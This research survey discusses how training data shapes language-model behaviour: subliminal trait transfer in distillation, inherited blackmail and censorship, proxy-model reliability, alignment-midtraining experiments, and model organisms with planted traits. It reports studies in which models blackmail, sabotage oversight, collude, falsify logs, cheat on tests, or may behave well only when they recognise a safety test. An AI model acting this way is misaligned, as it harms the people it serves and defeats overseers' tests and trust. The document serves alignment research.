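The step never points away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. A student with different starting weights has different derivatives, so its step need not point towards the teacher's trait. Chauhan and Shah study an extreme case in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*. A small network trained on a teacher's responses to pure noise learns to recognise handwritten digits if the two networks started from the same weights.

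The calculation assumes that the student matches the teacher's full output. In most of the language experiments, the student is trained only on words sampled from the teacher, and *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* notes that transfer is harder to explain in that case. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* offers one possible explanation. It found in two open models that the student learns a single direction in its activations, similar to the one that the teacher's instructions produce.

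Subliminal effects are also easy to confuse with ordinary drift. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* notes that fine-tuning on almost anything can change how a model answers a question like "What is your favorite tree?", and warns against focusing on the traits that happened to transfer.

### Traits inherited across model families

Students can also inherit traits from teachers with different base models, which subliminal learning of this kind doesn't explain. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) describes an experiment on Gemini 3 Flash that kept 10,000 prompts fixed and varied which models answered them. The pretrained Flash model learned to blackmail in a test scenario and to doubt that the year was 2026 when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they came from the models that had answered the prompts in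 OLMo's training data. A third trait, expressing distress when told repeatedly that it was wrong, depended much less on which model wrote the answers and decreased when the prompts changed. Traits of the same model can therefore come from different features of its training data.

The team then looked for the prompts responsible for blackmail and picked out 540 where one of the answers involved role-play. Using Gemini's answers for these prompts and OLMo's for the rest was enough to produce blackmail, and doing the reverse removed it. But deleting the 540 prompts and keeping Gemini's other answers had almost no effect. The results were the same for confusion about the year, using 734 prompts that mentioned dates.

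*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) largely reproduced the blackmail result with openly available models. The student, Nemotron 3 Super, blackmailed in 4.7% of trials before fine-tuning. Conmy fine-tuned it on 20,000 prompts answered by Gemma 4 31B, which blackmails in nearly every trial, and then varied what happened to the 844 role-play prompts.

| Role-play prompts | Student's blackmail rate |
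|---|---|
| Kept, with Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| Deleted | 26.2% |
| Kept, with a Qwen model's answers | 8.7% |

The first rate averages three training seeds, which ranged from 21% to 31%, so the fall to 8.7% is probably not chance.

Redundancy explains part of this. If many kinds of Gemma's answers can each teach blackmail, deleting one kind changes nothing. But replacing one kind should then change nothing either, and it led to an improvement. The replacement answers must have worked against the trait by showing the student what a different assistant does in such situations. Without the deletion run, one might attribute the whole improvement to removing Gemma's role-play.

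Conmy found a similar pattern with censorship. A Qwen model that denies well-documented facts about subjects such as Tiananmen taught a Llama student to deny about 35% of them, compared with 1% before training. A classifier had already removed all the conversations related to sensitive Chinese topics, only four of the 20,000. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers lowered the rate to about 5%, while adding the same questions with Qwen's answers raised it to 48%.

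In some cases no trait transferred. Gemma's tendency to blackmail did not transfer to a Qwen base model, although a milder form of another Gemma model's distress did. Nobody yet knows what determines whether a trait transfers.

Two studies from late November 2026 continue this work. *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (Koghuashvili, 2026) compared students of an ordinary Qwen model with students of a version trained to favour gambles. The altered version sometimes made excuses for breaking a rule. Each teacher wrote three datasets, and the altered version's students learned to make excuses too, even when they were trained on dilemmas where neither option broke a rule. A filter for rule violations would remove nothing from those dilemmas, although the teacher's preference for gambles might still be visible in them.

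*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) presents a method that identifies a planted trait without labels, using paired datasets from a teacher with the trait and a clean teacher. A trait that readers and classifiers miss may therefore still be detectable in other ways.

### Breaking the link

The best remedy for a visible feature is to rewrite the text so that the features no longer coincide. The team with the medical answers could rewrite half of the wrong ones in a cautious tone and half of the sound ones in a confident tone, to supply the two missing combinations. But the rewriter may introduce a new feature. Conmy used a Qwen model's answers to reduce blackmail, and another student had learned to deny facts about China from the same model's answers. Having one model rewrite all the answers, including those whose tone stays the same, is safer because every dataset then carries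 the same traces of that model.

Teams that write their data from scratch can assign each feature independently before generating the text. They still have to check their instructions, because a request for "subtly harmful advice" sets both the content and the apparent attitude. Some features are also linked by meaning. For example, an answer cannot openly explain a flaw and also keep it hidden. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues note that in their medical data, giving bad advice is both the task and a form of misalignment.

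If the starting model already has the trait, a different starting model may help. Conmy switched from the Qwen base model to a Llama model for the censorship experiment because the Qwen model already censored its answers and the Llama model hardly did. The effect in the Qwen model remains unknown.

Without any of these, a team can still estimate the joint effect. Training on confident, wrong medical answers instead of cautious, sound ones raised misalignment by 18 points, which is all a developer needs to know to decide whether to use the dataset. A developer who wants to keep the wrong answers but make them sound less confident, perhaps to train a classifier that detects bad advice, would need to know the separate effects of wrongness and confidence.

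## Effects that depend on scale, settings and later training

Suppose the team with the medical answers separates wrongness from tone and finds that wrong answers raise the misalignment rate by 15 points. Every model in the experiment was the same size, was trained at the same learning rate and had no further training before the test. These shared conditions can't explain the difference between treatment and control, but they can affect how large it is.

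If $z$ is 0 for a small model and 1 for a large one, the effect of the wrong answers is

$$\tau(z) = b_1 + b_{12}z$$

where $b_{12}$ is the interaction between the data and the model size. An experiment with small models estimates only $b_1$. If $b_1$ is 15 and $b_{12}$ is −15, wrong answers have no effect on the large model, yet the small models would give the same results as if $b_{12}$ were zero. A careful experiment can therefore be right about its own models and wrong about others.

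### Learning rates and the ranking of datasets

Developers often choose pretraining data by training a small proxy model on each candidate dataset with identical settings. They then pass the dataset that performs best to another team, which tunes the settings for the full-sized model. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that a slight change in the proxy's learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's weights, can change which dataset performs best.

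Researchers trained GPT-2 Small on the web corpus DCLM and on a version of it with more of the repetitive text removed. The original corpus gave a lower prediction error and better benchmark scores at the lower of two similar learning rates, but the version with less repetition did better on both measures at the higher rate. The researchers used three seeds, and practitioners might reasonably choose either learning rate.

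Identical settings look like the fairest comparison, since a difference in learning rate would otherwise be a confounder. Wang, Wu and colleagues argue that this comparison answers the wrong question for a developer, who will tune the settings to whichever dataset wins. They define the best dataset as

$$D^{*} = \arg\min_{i}\; \min_{\lambda}\; \ell(D_i, \lambda)$$

where $\ell(D_i, \lambda)$ is the error on held-out text after training on dataset $D_i$ with settings $\lambda$. The learning rate can now differ between treatment and control, but only because the data call for different rates, so the difference is part of what the developer wants to measure. Someone studying what the data do at one particular learning rate still needs identical settings.

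A single training step shows how the ranking can flip. With learning rate $\eta$, the step reduces the held-out error by approximately

$$\eta\,a - \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 c$$

Here $a$ measures how well the direction that reduces the training error also reduces the held-out error, and $c$ measures how sharply the held-out error curves along that direction. Suppose dataset A has $a = 5$ and $c = 40$, and dataset B has $a = 4$ and $c = 10$. These invented values give the following reductions in error.

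| Learning rate | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.048 | 0.040 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Best rate for each dataset | 0.31 | 0.80 |

A does better at the low rate because its direction is better and the curvature hardly matters. At the higher rate, the curvature hurts A more than it hurts B.

Wang, Wu and colleagues recommend training proxy models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that the first term dominates. The ranking then depends mainly on how similar each dataset is to the held-out text, which changes little with model size. But the one-step argument doesn't guarantee the right answer. In the last row of the table, A wins at the low rate, but B is much better when each dataset has its best rate. Wang, Wu and colleagues also prove that the method works for random-feature models, a simplified kind of network, if the network is wide enough and the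 learning rate low enough. For language models, the evidence that it works comes from experiments.

In those experiments, the team compared 23 datasets that differed in their mix of sources, quality filtering, deduplication or original corpus. It did more than 20,000 training runs, partly because it tuned the larger models separately for each dataset. At the usual learning rates, the dataset rankings from three small proxy models had a rank correlation below 0.75 with the ranking from a tuned GPT-2 Large. At rates below 0.0001, the correlation was above 0.92 for all three. Lowering GPT-2 Small's learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00001 raised the correlation between its ranking and that of a tuned one-billion-parameter Pythia model to above 0.95.

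These results cover models of up to a billion parameters, trained in a single pass over their data and evaluated on prediction error and ordinary benchmarks. The method may work less well for questions about behaviour, because a model trained at a tiny learning rate learns little and may never become capable of blackmail, whatever its data contain.

### Consistency across model sizes

*Small-to-Large Generalization* gives more encouraging evidence about proxy models at ordinary scales. It compares models of several sizes, up to 760 million parameters, trained on ten datasets. Six of the datasets came from single sources such as Wikipedia, and four were the output of data-selection methods. Across the ten datasets, the errors of models with 57 million parameters correlated highly with those of the largest models, although the smaller models were trained with 175 times less compute. The smallest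 models, with 40 million parameters and 370 times less compute than the largest, still predicted the largest models' errors well on four of the six tests, but did worse on the two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA.

A small model could be a useful proxy for a large one even when it failed the test. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, small models did no better than guessing, yet their prediction errors still tracked those of the large models. This is a good reason to record the probability a small model gives to a harmful answer as well as how often it chooses that answer, since the rate may stay near zero even when the data changes the probability.

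Both studies found that small models can often rank datasets as larger ones do, but Wang, Wu and colleagues used a harder test. *Small-to-Large Generalization* changes the scale, while Wang, Wu and colleagues also tune the large model to each dataset. Several of their 23 datasets were also close variants of one another, whereas most of the ten in *Small-to-Large Generalization* were distinct sources. Proxy models probably predict large differences between datasets fairly reliably, but small differences are more likely to depend on the settings.

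A high rank correlation doesn't rule out mistakes in ordering datasets with similar results. If a proxy ranked 23 datasets correctly except for reversing 11 separate pairs of neighbours, the correlation would still be 0.989. Rank correlation also doesn't measure effect size. Every effect could be ten times smaller in the large model without changing the ranking.

Fine-tuning data shows a similar pattern. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.82 when subsets selected with a 1.5-billion-parameter model were used to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model. The better subsets tended to stay competitive, but their order changed somewhat.

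The greatest risk is a behaviour that small models can't show or learn. König and colleagues point out that nobody can study such a behaviour using proxies smaller than the size at which it appears. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like an example. The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, and wrote documents in which the AI either follows a charter of fairness rules or minimises costs. Each model was midtrained on one kind of document, then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. The researchers then tested the models on cases in which the two motives led to different choices.

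Training the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on 50 million tokens of charter documents raised its share of charter-following choices from 22% to 65%. The effect was also clear in the 27-billion-parameter version and in GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters. The documents had no effect on the 4-billion-parameter version at any dose from 1 million to 50 million tokens, so a team using that model as a proxy for larger ones would have concluded that documents like these don't influence a model's motives.

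### Fine-tuning as a substitute for pretraining

Researchers who can't afford pretraining often fine-tune an already trained model on the text they want to study. König and colleagues objected that repeated fine-tuning overestimates how much private text a model leaks. Besides the repetition, fine-tuning differs from pretraining because the dataset is far smaller and researchers usually test the model immediately afterwards.

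In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out from a model's outputs whether a particular text was in its training data. According to *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), these attacks often fail on models pretrained on web-scale data. Some apparent successes arose because the training and comparison texts were of different kinds. The attacks work much better on fine-tuned models.

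*SOFT* (2025) measured this leakage in Pythia models using AUC, the probability that an attack scores a text from the training data higher than one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. After three passes through the fine-tuning data, some attacks reached 0.9. Leakage grew with the number of passes but was already substantial after one, so repetition doesn't fully explain it. The small dataset and the short gap between training and testing probably matter too.

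The effect of model size on memorisation can also depend on the fine-tuning method. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models memorised much more when fine-tuning changed the model's parameters, but that size made little difference in prompt-based fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning could also understate the effect of pretraining on behaviour. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Ji and colleagues that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining is far more robust. If so, fine-tuning a finished model on stories about rogue AI might overstate the immediate effect the stories would have in pretraining and understate how long it would last.

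A team that can't afford pretraining can make the substitute more realistic. It could mix the stories into a large amount of ordinary text, train on each story only once, and then continue training on ordinary text before the test. Varying the length of that last stage would show how quickly the effect fades. The result would still depend on when the stories appeared, as it did for the documents about bad conduct in Tice and colleagues' experiment.

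### OpenAI's midtraining experiment

Tice and colleagues tested their models mostly on questions close to the documents they had added. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI reused those documents to check whether the effects survive the training that a reasoning model receives and appear in more realistic tests.

The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models from 2025. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents in which AIs behave well, about 340 million tokens, and another on 230,000 in which AIs behave badly. A third copy, the baseline, skipped this stage. They then trained all three to reason, using example solutions and reinforcement learning on maths, programming and other questions. They left out safety training because it could have hidden or strengthened the effect of the documents.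 The finished models did about equally well on difficult science questions and programming problems.

As expected, the model trained on good conduct was the most aligned on the two-option questions from Tice and colleagues, followed by the baseline and then the model trained on bad conduct. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and all three models chose the good option more often. The gap was also smaller on the textbook questions, which are slightly further from the documents than the article questions.

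The researchers then ran seven chat tests. One measured compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, and another looked for deception in conversations selected from real ChatGPT use. The other five covered blackmail, sabotage of oversight, emergent misalignment, answers about the model's own goals, and concern for people's long-term well-being. The model trained on good conduct and the one trained on bad conduct scored about the same on five of the seven tests. The model trained on good conduct did better on blackmail, and the one trained on *bad* conduct did better on well-being. Both did at least as well as the baseline on all seven.

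The three models did not rank consistently across the agentic tests, in which a model works through a task with tools. These tests included opportunities to break rules secretly and programming problems that a model could pass only by cheating. The model trained on good conduct was the best at avoiding collusion and falsified logs but the worst at honestly verifying long documents. The models' average results across the agentic tests did not differ significantly.

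OpenAI's main explanation for the chat results is salience. Documents about AIs facing moral choices may make the topic more prominent in the model, whichever choice the AIs make, and reinforcement learning may then teach good conduct more efficiently. This resembles the shared effect $s$ in the pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues. On most of the chat tests, adding documents of either kind seems to have helped, and what the AIs did in them made little difference.

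The experiment can't confirm this, because the other two models were trained on 340 million more tokens than the baseline, all machine-written and in a few fixed styles. A fourth copy trained on equally long documents about, say, disputes between neighbours would show whether it matters that the documents are about AI. If that copy improved as much as the others, the salience explanation would be wrong.

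Another possible explanation is that both models trained on the documents learned to recognise safety tests and behave well in them, without becoming safer in ordinary use. The documents describe AIs in situations that look like such tests. OpenAI did not control for awareness of being tested and recommends that future studies do. One way to start would be to compare results on invented scenarios with results on real conversations, which should look less like tests.

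Some of the odd results may also be due to chance. OpenAI describes one run per condition and has no good explanation for why bad examples sometimes led to better behaviour. With three models and this many tests, a few reversals are not surprising.

### Why the results differ

The disagreement between OpenAI and Tice and colleagues is hard to interpret because several features of the recipe changed together.

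| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini |
| Documents | About 1% of the tokens, mixed with other text | A separate stage with no other text |
| Later training | Example conversations and preferences, with safety examples | Reasoning on maths, code and questions, without safety examples |
| Main tests | Two-option questions | The same questions, plus chat and agentic tests |

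Safety examples made up only about 7% of the conversations and 10% of the preference pairs in the original study's later training, but they might still have preserved or strengthened the effect of the documents. Reasoning training may have weakened the effect, or a larger model may respond less to this kind of document.

In OpenAI's own tests, the same three finished models differed clearly on questions close to the documents and hardly at all on most of the others. Later training can't have completely erased the documents' effect, so the distance between documents and test must account for part of the pattern. On this limited evidence, Tice and colleagues were right about the questions they tested, but their results are a poor guide to how a reasoning model behaves when it works with tools.

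Anthropic's experiments were more favourable. Kutasov and colleagues trained a smaller Claude model on documents about Claude's principles, then on general chat and tool-use examples. A control model received only the general examples. Both then went through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The model trained on the documents behaved better in tests such as the blackmail scenario, which the documents did not describe, and it kept this advantage throughout reinforcement learning.

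The documents in this experiment explained principles and reasons, while most of OpenAI's described an AI choosing between two actions. The later training also rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct answers in maths and code. Either difference could explain why the effect lasted. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other developers may get different results because of details of Anthropic's training that they haven't documented.

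Baines and colleagues tested the influence of later training. After training on 190 million tokens of charter documents, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter in 90% of test cases. They then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) changed to show the cheaper choice where the charter required a different one, and the rate fell to 13%. In the opposite experiment, with cost-minimising documents and 2% charter examples, the share of cost-minimising choices fell from 92% to 46%.

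The two charter models still described and endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation. Measuring only what the models said about themselves would have shown almost no effect from the 164 examples.

The effect also depended on the method of later training. With Gemma 4 26B, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy example answers. They raised it by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same kind of ambiguous task, without written reasoning. The control model had trained on 50 million tokens of ordinary text, while the other model had trained on 190 million tokens of charter documents, so neither figure perfectly isolates the charter's effect. But this mismatch was the same for both methods, so it doesn't explain the 26-point difference.

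The effect of a fine-tuning dataset can also depend on the model's earlier training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, report that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on beforehand.

### How the training method changes the conclusions

Researchers sometimes give a model a known flaw and then check whether tools for inspecting its internal workings can find it. They call such a model a model organism. If the training method affects how easily the tools find the flaw, researchers may learn little about the tools in general from a test that uses only one training method.

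Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless quirks, including a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations, in two models of about a billion parameters. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every method. The tools' success still varied greatly between methods, and the ranking of the methods often changed with the quirk and sometimes with the base model. Results for one quirk changed little when they retrained the models on the same data in a different order, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the variation.

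Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, studied 80 models that another team had trained, using supervised fine-tuning, to follow hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. Wang and colleagues retrained each model from the same starting point with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. The supervised versions kept 86% of the original model's score for chat quality but only 47% of its score for natural-looking reasoning. The DPO versions recovered much of the loss.

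The researchers ran nine tools on both the damaged and the retrained models. The logit lens, which translates a model's activations into words, tended to improve more at revealing the rule when retraining had restored more of the model's general ability. Testing it only on the damaged models could therefore have made it seem less useful than it is.

The pattern was less simple in a second set of models, which were given biases in medical reasoning. For a bias about race, a similar tool uncovered more of the bias in models with better medical accuracy (correlation 0.49). For a bias about gender, it uncovered less in models with better chat quality (correlation −0.40).

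Wang, Bau and Wallace caution that these links are correlational. They chose the training method, so comparing methods can show its effect on what the tools find. But they did not vary general ability separately from the training method's other effects, any of which could have made the flaw easier or harder to find.

When experiments measure the effect of training data through a model's activations, the result can also depend on the training method. If harmful medical answers leave a clear trace in the activations after supervised fine-tuning, the trace might come from the fine-tuning method as much as from the harmful content. Comparison with a model trained on a matched control dataset removes effects the method has on every model, but it can't show whether harmful answers would leave the same trace under direct preference optimisation (DPO).

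### Repeating the comparison

To find out whether an effect depends on a fixed factor, a team has to repeat the comparison at another value of that factor. This gives a two-by-two design, with a treatment and a control at each value. With $n$ runs in each of the four groups and a standard deviation of $s$ between repeated runs, the interaction has a standard error of $2s/\sqrt{n}$.

Suppose that training on wrong medical answers raises misalignment by 15 points in a small model and by 5 in a large one. If $s$ is 5 points and there are two runs per group, each effect has a standard error of 5. The first effect is clearly different from zero and the second is not. But the 10-point difference between the effects has a standard error of 7.1, so it could well be chance, and these results don't establish that the effect depends on model size. Detecting a true difference of 10 points with 80% probability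 would take about eight runs per group, or 32 in all.

Some factors take much less compute to vary than others. Adding tests that are further from the training data requires no new training, so teams have little excuse for using only tests that resemble it. Varying the later training also takes fairly little compute, because a team can fine-tune several copies of one midtrained model in different ways. But those copies share whatever happened by chance in midtraining, so repeating the fine-tuning with new seeds does not show how the results would vary with a new midtraining run.

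Controlled variation could help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic got different results. Researchers would train one copy of a pretrained model on OpenAI's good-conduct documents, a second on Anthropic's documents about principles, and a third on neutral documents of the same length. They would then make two versions of each, training one with reinforcement learning on maths and code and the other with reinforcement learning for harmlessness. Running both companies' tests on all six models would show whether the type of document, the later training or the choice of test matters most. Repeating the experiment with new seeds would show how reliable the result is.

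Model size is usually the most expensive factor to vary, and two sizes may not be enough. Baines and colleagues found no effect at 4 billion parameters and a 43-point effect at 12 billion, so a comparison of 12 and 27 billion would have missed the change. König and colleagues stress that experiments with proxy models alone cannot show whether their results hold at a larger scale. If a team can afford only one large treatment run and one large control run, it should first use the small models to predict the difference and decide how close the result must be to count as agreement. A single pair can show that a prediction is badly wrong, but it can't measure the large-scale effect precisely.
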